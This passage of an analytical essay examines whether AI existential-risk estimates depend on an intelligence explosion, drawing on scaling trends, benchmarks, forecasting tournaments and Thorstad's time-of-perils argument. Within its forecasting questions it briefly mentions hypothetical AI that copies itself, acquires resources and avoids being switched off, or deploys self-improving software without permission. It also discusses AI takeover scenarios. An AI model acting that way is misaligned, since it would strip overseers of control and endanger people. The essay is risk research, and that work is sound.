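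Diminishing returns are a much smaller problem for the scaling argument than for the self-improvement argument, because capability that keeps rising linearly eventually passes any given level. Chess programs gained an average of 37.6 Elo points a year between 1957 and 2019, while the computing power they used rose by a factor of 10^8. They went from novice level to far above the best human. By 2021 the leading program had a rating of 3547, 665 points above the highest rating a person has ever reached. Under the usual Elo formula, a player with that record rating would score about 2% against the program.

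BP's success rate in oil exploration rose with computing power, but it also fell by 14 percentage points a year as the easier wells ran out. To keep the same success rate, BP would have had to double its computing power roughly every year. Taking power from people might resemble exploring for oil more than playing chess, because people can improve their defences as AI improves. In that case, steady gains in capability might never be enough for AI to take power.

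Ord notes that the gains in chess look linear only because Elo ratings are logarithmic. An extra 242 points multiplies the odds of beating a fixed opponent by about four.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from computing power. Thompson and colleagues attribute 88% of the variation in chess performance to it, but methods improved over the same decades as computers got faster. They mention a study which found that a modern program running on an ordinary 1994 computer would have played at the level of Garry Kasparov, then world champion. IBM's Deep Blue reached that level several years later, with far more computing power. Progress in methods is part of the scaling argument, so this does not refute it, but computing power alone may improve performance less than the table suggests.

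### What benchmarks can show

Thorstad invites defenders of the singularity hypothesis to name a plausible measure of intelligence that has consistently grown exponentially, and says that nobody has. The time horizon is now a candidate. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an exponential curve fits the data from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a linear or hyperbolic one. The hyperbolic curve's worse fit suggests that no intelligence explosion was under way in those years.

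But exponential growth in task length does not necessarily mean exponential growth in intelligence. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. He found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Outside that range, difficulty rises roughly with the logarithm of the time people need, so when the time horizon doubles at regular intervals, the difficulty of the tasks AI can complete rises roughly linearly.

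The growth rate of time horizons is better established than their length. METR (2026) measured human completion times for only 5 of its 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), a blogger writing as ErnestScribbler found that allowing for uncertainty in the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10%. But a systematic error in those times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. At one doubling every seven months, that would shift a forecast by about eight months.

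The same question about scales applies to Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI found that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and in November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that each point makes AI research 9% more productive. If so, 14 points make it 3.3 times as productive, and a linear rise in points means exponential growth in AI's usefulness to researchers.

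Thorstad himself suggests measuring intelligence with the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of visual puzzles by the computer scientist François Chollet. Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency at acquiring new skills, and each puzzle requires the solver to work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, in May 2025, according to the paper by Chollet and colleagues that introduced it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% in November 2026, according to ARC Prize, which runs the test.

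That is very fast progress, but a percentage cannot show whether intelligence grew exponentially. The score rose 32-fold, the share of puzzles the models got wrong fell 23-fold, and the odds of solving a puzzle rose more than 700-fold. The test gives no basis for choosing one of these as the measure of growth in intelligence. The score is also already too high to double again, so it will level off whether AI's reasoning ability stalls or accelerates.

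High benchmark scores can also exaggerate how useful AI is. Training by trial and error works best when a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, and many benchmarks test this kind of work. In METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues included tasks that require more judgement. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

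Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tries to measure this gap. At an 80% success rate, benchmark trends imply task lengths 33 times as long as those OpenAI found in its own research work, and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or a delay of about three years at one doubling every seven months. Naam also finds that the gap is widening, which would make the delay longer. These findings are a good reason to push back forecast dates, especially for a takeover that depends on strategy and persuasion, but they do not show that progress on real work will stop.

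### Smooth progress as an argument against risk

El Louadi (2025) argues in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that the smoothness of AI progress is evidence against existential risk. Performance has followed power laws over more than six orders of magnitude, improving it has required more and more spending, and people have designed every major advance. El Louadi concludes that companies increase capability by using more resources, which humans control, and that this refutes the self-improvement mechanism Good and Bostrom described.

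The two charts in the paper are weak evidence for this. One shows the loss of leading models falling smoothly from 2012 to 2025, with no sign of self-improvement. El Louadi calculated this line from the growth of computing power and a scaling law, not from measured losses, so it would look the same even if AI had begun to discover better training methods.

The other chart shows yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, falling from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, while annual spending rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion. By 2025 the leading models answered about 90% of the questions correctly, so another 16-point gain was impossible regardless of spending.

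El Louadi's stronger point is that nobody had observed sustained, autonomous self-improvement by late 2025. This is weak evidence against an intelligence explosion, because Good's argument is about machines that can design AI better than people can, and no such machine existed.

Progress has also become less steady since then. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic's AI capabilities had been improving about twice as fast as before October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's own contribution to research probably explains most of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

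Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates how much AI would have to speed up researchers' work for overall AI progress to double. If computing power and better methods used to contribute equally to progress, and computing power keeps growing at the same rate, methods have to improve three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, so their own work has to speed up more than threefold. Cotra's rough estimate is tenfold, close to the twelvefold speedup that Anthropic's staff informally report. If this is right, AI is already contributing to progress, which weakens El Louadi's claim that progress comes only from what people put in.

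Even if El Louadi is right that no intelligence explosion will ever happen, the same facts would support a risk estimate based on scaling, which depends on predictable returns on spending. El Louadi's other claims would do more to lower the estimate. El Louadi argues that current models have no autonomous aims and that standard techniques have greatly reduced their failures, so anyone who bases a risk estimate on scaling has to explain why this would change in more capable systems. If progress depends on ever-larger purchases, governments and investors can also stop it by cutting off the money. They would have much less control over an explosion that ran on existing computers.

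### How long computing power can keep growing

Spending cannot grow at its recent rate for long, even if nobody tries to stop it. Whitfill and colleagues find that OpenAI's research computing has grown at nearly the same rate as the time horizon, about 3.3-fold a year. If a developer spends $10 billion this year and a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing power each year, the developer would have to spend about $730 billion a year in five years and $9.5 trillion in eight to sustain the trend. The latter is nearly a third of current US output. Cunningham and colleagues name electricity, capital and the growth of the wider economy as possible limits.

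Eight years at this rate would still multiply computing power by about 14,000. By Thompson and colleagues' figures, that increase would add about 1,000 Elo points in chess, roughly the difference between a good club player and the world champion. So more computing power could improve AI a great deal before the money ran out, although nobody knows whether a similar improvement in general ability would make AI dangerous.

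A slowdown in computing would also slow the search for better methods, because researchers need computers to test their ideas. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, if computing power grows half as fast, the length of tasks AI can complete also grows half as fast. When they apply the model to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028, AI with a 50% chance of completing a month-long task arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. AI with an 80% chance arrives seven years later than the simple trend implies.

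The model assumes that research depends on computing power and not on labour, which rules out an explosion driven by software alone, so it shows what scaling could achieve without much help from AI systems doing research. The next table uses similar figures. It assumes that computing power grows 3.3-fold a year and that better methods make each unit 3.5 times as effective each year, which is Whitfill and colleagues' estimate. Together, these multiply "effective" computing power by about 11.6 a year. In the last two columns, this growth lasts four years and then slows sharply.

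| Increase needed for dangerous AI | Time with no slowdown | Growth falls to 50% a year | Growth falls to 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million times | 5.6 years | 14 years | 46 years |
| 1 billion times | 8.5 years | 31 years | 119 years |

Whether a risk estimate has to assume self-improvement therefore depends largely on its deadline. Only the slowest case in the table would put dangerous AI beyond 2100, so under most of these assumptions an estimate for the whole century does not need self-improvement. An estimate for the next ten years does need it, unless the required increase is small enough to reach before growth slows. A forecaster who continues the fast trend past the slowdown has to explain what replaces the missing computing power. AI could do more of the research, or it could enrich the economy enough to pay for more chips, and both are feedback loops.

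AI that made research a few times more productive could offset part of the slowdown without causing an intelligence explosion, even with r below 1. Such a forecast may therefore need only the weak singularity hypothesis.

Recent trends may already include some self-improvement. If METR is right about Anthropic, anyone who extrapolates from progress in 2026 is counting AI's contribution to research, even if they call it a scaling forecast. To isolate the effect of scaling, a forecaster could start from the seven-month doubling time of 2019 to 2025, when AI contributed much less, and then allow for slower growth in computing power.

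## Whether forecasters who expect faster growth give higher risk estimates

People who forecast existential risk from AI often forecast AI progress too, so their answers can show whether those who expect faster growth give higher risk estimates. Such a correlation would be the simplest evidence that risk estimates depend on an intelligence explosion, but it could have other causes. For example, someone who thinks the world nearly always changes slowly will tend to doubt both an intelligence explosion and human extinction, even if neither doubt depends on the other.

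Asking one person for two risk estimates, one assuming a fast takeoff and the other a slow one, reveals more than comparing different forecasters. The two estimates are the conditional risks in the total-probability formula, and the gap between them measures how much that person's overall estimate depends on growth. Another good test is whether people who change their minds about growth also change their risk estimates. Existing studies report many correlations, a few conditional estimates and very little evidence from people who changed their minds.

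### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. According to the institute's *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, the 169 participants included 80 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-range predictions) and 89 experts on various dangers to humanity.

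In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024), the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the figures were 12% and 2.13%. The experts also expected faster progress, with an AI system first winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, compared with 2035 for the superforecasters.

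The correlation is in the expected direction, but a five-year disagreement about a mathematics contest can hardly explain an eightfold difference in estimates of extinction risk. The experts also gave higher estimates for every other extinction risk in the tournament, including nuclear weapons and biological threats, which beliefs about AI progress cannot explain. The difference was much larger for AI, so general pessimism probably explains only part of the disagreement about AI risk.

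AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the Olympiad's gold-medal standard in July 2025, earlier than either group had predicted. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares the two groups' forecasts on 38 questions resolved by mid-2025 and finds them about equally accurate overall. Their record so far is therefore no reason to prefer either group's risk estimates.

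### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried forecasters

Rosenberg and colleagues ran a follow-up study in April and May 2023 to find out why people disagreed so much. They recruited eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. They also recruited eleven "concerned" participants, who were AI safety researchers and generalists expected to put the risk of existential catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, recommended some of the concerned group. For eight weeks the participants read, argued online and met in pairs on video calls, where each had to summarise the other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

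The estimates hardly changed. The sceptics' median estimate of an existential catastrophe by 2100 went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six cited the response of governments or the public to AI risk as a reason. One of them, who went from 60% to 30%, thought this response made people more likely to coordinate and slow or stop AI research. The six lowered their estimates even though OpenAI had just released GPT-4, which was, if anything, a sign of fast progress. This is weak evidence, from very few people, that views about how people will respond to AI risk can change a risk estimate, though part of the effect on the participant who went from 60% to 30% came from expecting slower progress.

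Rosenberg and colleagues counted only extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years as an existential catastrophe. This definition excludes a permanent AI takeover that leaves the world prosperous. One concerned participant lowered an estimate after deciding that some of the danger lay in such a takeover. The study may therefore understate how much risk participants saw in a slow takeoff, since a gradual loss of control need not kill anyone.

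The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of cognitive work. Their disagreement was almost entirely about what would happen after that. Asked when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future, the median concerned participant said 2045 and the median sceptic said 2450, while three sceptics said it never would.

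Some of this 405-year gap comes from different views of takeoff. Concerned participants argued that human-level AI would quickly speed up further AI research. Sceptics expected that many important tasks would still need people and that progress in robotics would be slow. But the date also depends on what people choose to do with AI. The median sceptic gave a 20% chance, and the median concerned participant a 4% chance, that powerful AI would exist by 2100 but not be widely deployed, perhaps because it cost too much or people decided against it.

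### Risk with and without explosive growth

Rosenberg and colleagues also came close to asking for risk under fast and slow growth. Participants gave the probability of an event, then the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 if that event happened. The researchers used these answers to calculate the risk if the event did not happen. Three of the events concern growth, and the table shows each group's medians.

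| Event | Probability (concerned; sceptics) | Concerned group's risk if it happens; if not | Sceptics' risk if it happens; if not |
|---|---|---|---|
| World output grows more than 15% in some year by 2070 | 43%; 2% | 26%; 19.8% | 0.5%; 0.1% |
| By 2030, the computing needed for a leading result in a major field of AI falls 100-fold within a month | 15%; 2% | 32%; 23.1% | 0.3%; 0.1% |
| By 2030, an AI system writes software that is better at writing AI software, and deploys it, without asking | 10%; 2% | 30%; 20.7% | 0.21%; 0.1% |

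The correlation between growth forecasts and risk estimates is very strong. On the question about world output, the lowest estimate in the concerned group was 15% and the highest among the sceptics was 11.2%, so the two groups' estimates did not overlap. Part of the correlation may come from how the researchers chose participants, since picking people from the two extremes of a debate tends to exaggerate how strongly their opinions are correlated.

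The conditional estimates suggest much less dependence. If the concerned group adopted the sceptics' 2% probability of explosive economic growth but kept its own conditional risk estimates, its overall estimate would fall from about 22.5% (0.43 × 26% + 0.57 × 19.8%) to about 19.9%. That closes only a little over a tenth of the gap between the groups. The same substitution lowers the estimate by about 1.2 percentage points for the sudden gain in efficiency and 0.7 for the self-improving software. The median concerned participant's risk estimate without explosive growth is about forty times the median sceptic's estimate with it.

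The sceptics' estimates depend more on growth, in relative terms, than the concerned group's. The sceptics put the risk five times as high with explosive economic growth as without it, while the concerned group puts it only about 1.3 times as high. But a sceptic who became convinced that explosive growth was coming would still put the risk at only half a percent.

These figures probably understate how much the concerned group's estimates depend on an intelligence explosion. World output can't grow by 15% in a year unless people survive that year. If a superintelligence killed everyone before the economy had time to grow, the answer to the growth question would be no, and the 19.8% includes such cases. One concerned participant explicitly lowered a risk estimate because explosive growth would mean that humanity had survived the arrival of very advanced AI. The question about self-improving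 software may instead overstate the dependence, because an AI system that deploys new software without permission is already disobeying people, and some of the extra risk in that row may come from the disobedience.

Participants also disagreed about whether growth should raise or lower the estimate. Across both groups, ten said that a year of 15% growth would make an existential catastrophe more likely, eight said less likely and four said it would make no difference. Six of the eleven concerned participants said less likely, one of them because such growth would show that people had found a way to control powerful AI. These six should raise their risk estimates if they became convinced that explosive growth would never happen. The calculation from group medians is also very rough because the concerned group's median rises with growth, even though most of its members gave a lower figure.

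Growth still mattered to them. Rosenberg and colleagues measured how much each participant would expect to learn from the answer to a question, as a percentage of what they would learn from being told whether AI causes a catastrophe. For the median concerned participant, the question about explosive economic growth scored about 9%, far ahead of every other question, although it had an advantage because its deadline was 2070 and the others' was 2030. Beliefs about growth raise some individual estimates and lower others, so a simple comparison of the groups hides much of the effect.

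Nobody knows how reliable these conditional forecasts are. Participants estimated the risk if AI caused two deadly incidents by 2030, the second worse than the first. The concerned group's median was 37% when participants spent about ten minutes on the question and 17% when they spent about an hour. That 20-point difference is three times the effect of explosive growth on the same group's estimate. The answers about world output came from the longer exercise, so they deserve more weight than the other two rows of the table, which came from the shorter one.

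### Other explanations of the gap

Views on alignment seem to explain more than views on growth do. The concerned group's median risk estimate would fall to 2% if researchers found a theoretical solution to the alignment problem by 2030 that satisfied a panel chosen by the group. Ruling out explosive growth leaves the estimate at about 20%. The alignment solution would not change the median sceptic's estimate, partly because sceptics already doubted that AI systems would develop dangerous goals. They thought that goals requiring everyone's death were a small fraction of all possible goals, which is similar to Garfinkel's argument about aeroplane windows.

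The causes of extinction that each group expected also suggest that AI's goals are important. The concerned group gave a 12% chance that AI would intentionally cause human extinction by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.02%, a 600-fold difference. The chances they gave of people using AI to cause extinction were 0.5% and 0.03%, about a 17-fold difference. Faster growth would also make AI more dangerous when people misuse it, so a disagreement about growth alone should have widened both gaps. However, people may also think alignment is hard because they expect a fast takeoff to leave too little time for it, and the study cannot separate that reason from the others.

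Both groups' risk estimates depend partly on how people would respond. Sceptics expected people to notice early dangers and build good safeguards, and they stressed how hard it would be to kill everyone, including people in remote places. But the difficulty of killing everyone cannot explain most of the disagreement, because the median estimates for an event in which AI kills more than 60% of humanity within five years were still 32% among the concerned and 1% among the sceptics. The concerned group's risk estimate would rise to 40% if there were a declared war of at least a year between major powers by 2030, which is higher than for any of the three growth events in the table. Such a war would presumably make it harder for governments to cooperate on AI safety.

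Rosenberg and colleagues looked for questions that would be settled before 2030 and whose answers would bring the groups closer together. The best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The concerned group gave this a 25% chance and the sceptics 1%. For a typical pair with one member from each group, learning the answer would shrink the gap between their risk estimates from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average. The question about a sudden hundredfold gain in efficiency, which is much closer to an intelligence explosion, was also among the better ones, but its answer would resolve only about 1.4% of a typical pair's disagreement.

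Much of the remaining disagreement seems to come from how much scepticism extreme claims deserve. Both groups accepted Thorstad's principle that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they applied it to different claims. Sceptics thought it extraordinary that AI would kill a species that had survived for hundreds of thousands of years, while concerned participants thought the same of people continuing to live safely beside something smarter than themselves. Concerned participants also gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments, which sceptics thought were a poor guide to the future.

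A general expectation of slow change could explain the whole correlation between growth forecasts and risk estimates. Forecasters with this expectation would give lower probabilities to 15% economic growth, to AI displacing humans this century and to extinction, without any of these opinions causing the others. If so, Thorstad's objections to an intelligence explosion would do little to change the concerned group's risk estimates, though they might still lower its growth forecasts. The conditional figures fit this explanation fairly well but do not establish it, because in some cases nobody survives long enough for the economy to grow.

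Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, reach a similar view by studying what prominent writers on AI have argued. They hold that disputes over whether AI will transform society depend more on beliefs about history and technological change than on technical facts, and they treat whether the transformation would be good or bad as a separate question. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, for example, expects a singularity in the mid-2040s and welcomes it as humanity's "destiny", so a very strong belief in accelerating growth can go with optimism about the result.

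Timing accounts for another part of the gap. Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a wider set of bad outcomes, including the death of half of humanity and a severe fall in people's well-being.

| Period | Concerned group's median | Sceptics' median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the thousand years | 40% | 30% |

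Medians for separate periods need not add up to the median for the whole period. Over a thousand years, the concerned group and the sceptics nearly agree, and they differ mainly about when the harm would come. Someone who expects slower growth could therefore give a much lower estimate of the risk by 2100 without thinking AI is much safer in the end. But much of this agreement comes from the wider definition of harm. Before 2100, the concerned group's estimate is less than five times the sceptics' on this definition, compared with more than 150 times for existential catastrophe alone.

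### Surveys of AI researchers

Larger surveys cover both growth and risk but rarely show how the two sets of answers are related. In late 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Their median probability that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, was 5%. AI Impacts also asked some of them about the argument that, once AI did nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. About half of those asked thought the argument had at least an even chance of being broadly correct.

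AI Impacts reported these two results separately, so they do not show whether the researchers who accepted the argument also gave the high risk estimates. A researcher who gave an explosion a 50% chance and extinction a 5% chance could not have put the risk of extinction after an explosion above 10%, because 50% of 10% is 5%. That researcher would expect explosive progress without thinking it extremely dangerous. Cross-tabulating the answers of people who received both questions would show how common this combination is.

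Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts found two clusters, one that saw AI as a tool people can control and one that saw it as an agent they might not be able to control. Only 21% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence, and the least worried tended to be the least familiar with such ideas. That fits the explanation based on alignment, although people may also read about these ideas because they are already worried. Unfamiliarity cannot explain the views of the sceptics in Rosenberg and colleagues' study, who summarised the other side's arguments well and still rejected them.

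Asking about each step of an argument is a better way to find where forecasters disagree. *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* describes a project in which the forecasting company Good Judgment asked superforecasters to assign a probability to each of Carlsmith's six premises. They also forecast when human-level AI would arrive and how likely it was to escape control and cause an existential catastrophe. A superforecaster who rejects the third premise disagrees with Carlsmith about how hard alignment is, while one who rejects the fifth doubts that AI would succeed in disempowering humanity.

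None of the six premises is about takeoff speed, however. A forecaster might give the fifth a low probability because they expect AI to improve slowly, or because they expect people to respond well even if it improves quickly. To tell these reasons apart, the forecaster would have to estimate the fifth premise's probability twice, once assuming a slow takeoff and once assuming a fast one.

Surveying the same people repeatedly could also show whether their risk estimates change with their growth forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute has started LEAP, a long-running panel of AI experts. In a discussion of the launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, one reader hoped the panel would include questions about how particular interventions would change the risk. It would be just as useful to ask how fast and slow takeoffs would change the risk, especially if the panel answered again after a year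 of surprising progress.

### Patel and Erdil in November 2026

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel recently changed his mind about growth in a way that such a panel might record. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) writes that earlier in the year superintelligence had seemed at least most of a decade away. By November, he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He expected automated research to then produce so much progress in a single year that AI would equal the best human experts in every field by 2030.

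This is a change of view about acceleration as well as dates, and Patel attributes it partly to AI's progress in fields where a computer can check the answers. It would be good evidence about whether risk estimates depend on an intelligence explosion if Patel had given a risk estimate both before and after the change. We can't infer those estimates from the much earlier date for superintelligence, because someone who made the same change might become more worried about having less time to prepare, or might already have thought the danger just as great with a later arrival.

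Two weeks later Patel hosted a debate between the AI researchers Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel 2026). Erdil gave about a 20% chance, and Kokotajlo more than 50%, that an intelligence explosion would make AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. This is a weaker claim than the singularity hypothesis. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. He and other researchers also estimated r for computer chess at 0.83, below the level needed for acceleration, so a forecaster can take diminishing returns seriously and still see a substantial probability of an explosion within a few years.

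The gap this would create between their risk estimates depends on how much they think an explosion raises the risk. Suppose both agreed with forecaster A that the risk is 50% after an explosion and 2% otherwise. Moving from a 20% chance of an explosion to a 50% chance would raise the total risk from 11.6% to 26%. If both agreed with forecaster B that the risks are 15% and 10%, the same move would raise the total only from 11% to 12.5%.

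Patel said that Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed this was not a huge difference in probability, and that society needed a serious plan in either case. Another important disagreement was over how well future AI systems would treat people once those systems far exceeded humanity in numbers and ability, and how much it matters that today's systems mostly seem nice. That disagreement could leave their risk estimates far apart even if they agreed on the probability of an explosion.

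## The time of perils hypothesis and aligned superintelligence

People who agree about the probability of an intelligence explosion and the risk of existential catastrophe can still disagree about the value of lowering that risk. Preventing a catastrophe this century gains humanity about a hundred years if one will probably happen in the next century anyway, but it could gain millions of years if survival leads to lasting safety. Many people who expect lasting safety think superintelligent AI will provide it. The singularity hypothesis might therefore affect the value of reducing the risk, even for someone whose risk estimate does not depend on it.

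The time of perils hypothesis is the claim that existential risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives this period. The phrase comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who imagined civilisations on many planets inventing technologies that could destroy them. Some would limit those technologies in time and others would perish. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, examined what follows if the hypothesis is false, and developed the argument in *High risk, low reward* (2023). Thorstad argues that a higher risk usually weakens the belief that reducing existential risk has astronomical value, far beyond that of, say, reducing poverty.

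### The value of the future at a constant risk

Thorstad starts with a simple model that he credits to Ord. Each century of human existence has the same value, v. Each century also carries the same probability of existential catastrophe, r (here a level of risk, not the returns parameter), and nothing of value follows a catastrophe. The expected value of the future is then:

V = v(1 − r) / r

If r is 20%, the future is worth only 4v, or four centuries like this one. If r is 0.1%, it is worth 999v.

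Suppose someone cuts this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, without affecting later centuries. The chance of surviving this century rises from 80% to 82%, so the value of the future rises from 4v to 4.1v, a gain of 0.1v. If the risk were 2% per century, the future would be worth 49v, but cutting this century's risk by a tenth would raise the chance of survival by only 0.2 percentage points, so the gain would again be 0.1v. Even eliminating this century's risk would add just v in either case.

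Reducing the risk by a tenth would still be a huge benefit, equivalent to a tenth of a century of life for the whole human race, but realistic projects reduce it by much less. Thorstad points out that reducing the risk by a trillionth might do less good than lifting several people out of poverty.

More generous assumptions don't make reducing risk astronomically valuable if the risk stays at 20% per century. If each century is better than the last, so that the tenth century from now is worth 10v and the hundredth 100v, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 0.5v. If value grows with the square of time, the same cut is worth 4.5v. Cutting the risk by a tenth in this and every future century is worth about 0.56v. High risk limits all these figures because humanity probably won't last long enough to enjoy the better centuries. At a risk of 0.2% per century, cutting this century's risk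 by a tenth is worth almost 50,000v if value grows with the square of time.

### A short perilous period and a very safe future

The time of perils hypothesis changes the result by letting the risk fall. Suppose that it stays at r for N centuries and then drops permanently to a lower level, q. The value of the future becomes:

V = v(1 − (1 − r)^N)(1 − r)/r + v(1 − r)^N (1 − q)/q

The second term is the chance of surviving the perilous period multiplied by the value of the safe future after it. If the risk is 20% per century for two perilous centuries and 0.1% per century afterwards, humanity has a 64% chance of reaching a future worth 999v, and the total is about 641v. If the perilous period lasts twenty centuries, the chance of surviving it is only about 1%, and the total is about 15.5v.

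The table gives Thorstad's figures for the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, assuming a risk of 20% per century during the perilous period.

| Later risk per century | 2 perilous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3v | 0.1v |

So the perilous period must be short and the later risk very low. Even a fall from 20% to 1% after a perilous period of just two centuries would make the cut worth only 1.6v.

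If both conditions hold, a higher risk today makes prevention more valuable, as most people would expect. With two perilous centuries and a later risk of 0.1%, the cut is worth about 9v when the present risk is 10% and 16v when it is 20%. With twenty perilous centuries, a higher present risk makes the cut less valuable, about 1.4v at 10% and 0.4v at 20%. Thorstad's surprising result about pessimism therefore depends on rejecting a short time of perils.

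Many pessimists do not reject the time of perils hypothesis. Ord puts the existential risk over the next hundred years at one in six, but he also gives humanity about an even chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe. That chance would be zero if the risk stayed at one in six every century.

### Wisdom, wealth and other planets

Thorstad considers three reasons to expect the risk to fall. One is that humanity will become wise enough to handle its own technology, as Sagan and Ord both hope. Ord compares humanity to a young person who may acquire virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad replies that neither explains why this should happen soon or how it would reduce the risk so much. If a country with 5% of the world's people came to care equally about everyone, it would have twenty times as many people to protect. Thorstad thinks that even a twentyfold increase in concern falls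 far short of what the pessimist needs. Nobody knows how concern translates into safety, but if the risk fell in proportion, it would go from 20% to 1%, which reaches only the first row of the table. Voters would also probably reject a government much more patient than they are.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic argument is more precise. As people get richer, they gain less from consuming more and have more to lose in a catastrophe, so they should spend a growing share of their income on safety. In Aschenbrenner's model, this spending can eventually drive existential risk towards zero. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for the hypothesis but objects that the model treats consumption as the source of the danger. Pessimists worry mainly about new technologies such as AI and engineered diseases, rather than about climate change, which consumption does drive. Safety research can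 also create dangers. For example, a technology for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could send one towards it. Finally, the model's hopeful result assumes that society spends the best amount on safety, but countries have an incentive to leave the cost to others.

Settling other planets would protect humanity against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord estimates the total natural risk at only about one in 10,000 per century. A Martian colony would probably offer little protection against a misaligned superintelligence that had taken over Earth. Settlements many light years away might be safer, but they would come thousands of years too late for a short perilous period.

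These are good objections to each argument alone, but they are less decisive against a combination, since wealth could pay for better defences against disease while better institutions limited the misuse of those defences. Still, a combination would have to cut the risk about two hundredfold to reach 0.1%, and none of the three arguments comes close to showing a reduction that large.

### The argument Thorstad set aside

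In a footnote to *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad mentions the further possibility that AI could end the time of perils, perhaps by putting civilisation under a single entity able to manage existential risks. He leaves this aside because it raises too many questions for one paper. Some readers were dissatisfied because they thought AI was the main reason people believe the hypothesis. When one reader raised the point in an online discussion of the working paper, Thorstad answered that people could read him as "leaving open questions about AI and the Time of Perils". He added that views about AI might turn out to provide much of the support for astronomical value.

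A paper can reasonably leave out a large topic, but the omission limits what it can conclude. The working paper's abstract called the hypothesis "probably false", a claim that requires some reason to think AI will not make it true. The later version claims only that the hypothesis lacks good support, which is more defensible.

The online reference entry *time of perils* quotes part of a short argument from September 2022 in which the researcher Carl Shulman explains how AI could end this period of high risk. Shulman expects aligned AI to block threats from misaligned AI, "and many other things", and says AI police systems could enforce a treaty against weapons of mass destruction for billions of years. Shulman also expects cheap detection and sterilisation to protect people from engineered diseases, and thinks civilisation is more than 50% likely to reach some such stable state.

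This argument works only if aligned AI also makes pandemics, wars and unknown future technologies much less dangerous. Misalignment may be a danger that people face mainly once, while they are building the first very powerful systems, whereas nuclear weapons remain dangerous as long as they exist. But surviving misalignment would not remove the other risks. Ord attributes about 10 percentage points of the one-in-six risk to AI, which leaves nearly 7 from other sources. If the AI risk disappeared after this century and the rest continued, cutting this century's total risk by a tenth would be worth about 0.25v, which is more than 0.1v but far less than 16v.

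Not everyone who takes an intelligence explosion seriously assumes that aligned superintelligence would end the time of perils. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues for preparing now for many problems besides alignment. It considers the objection that only alignment is worth preparing for, because a misaligned superintelligence would take over and an aligned one could solve everything else. But some of the other problems might arrive before a superintelligence that could solve them, and a decision that gave one group permanent power might be impossible to undo.

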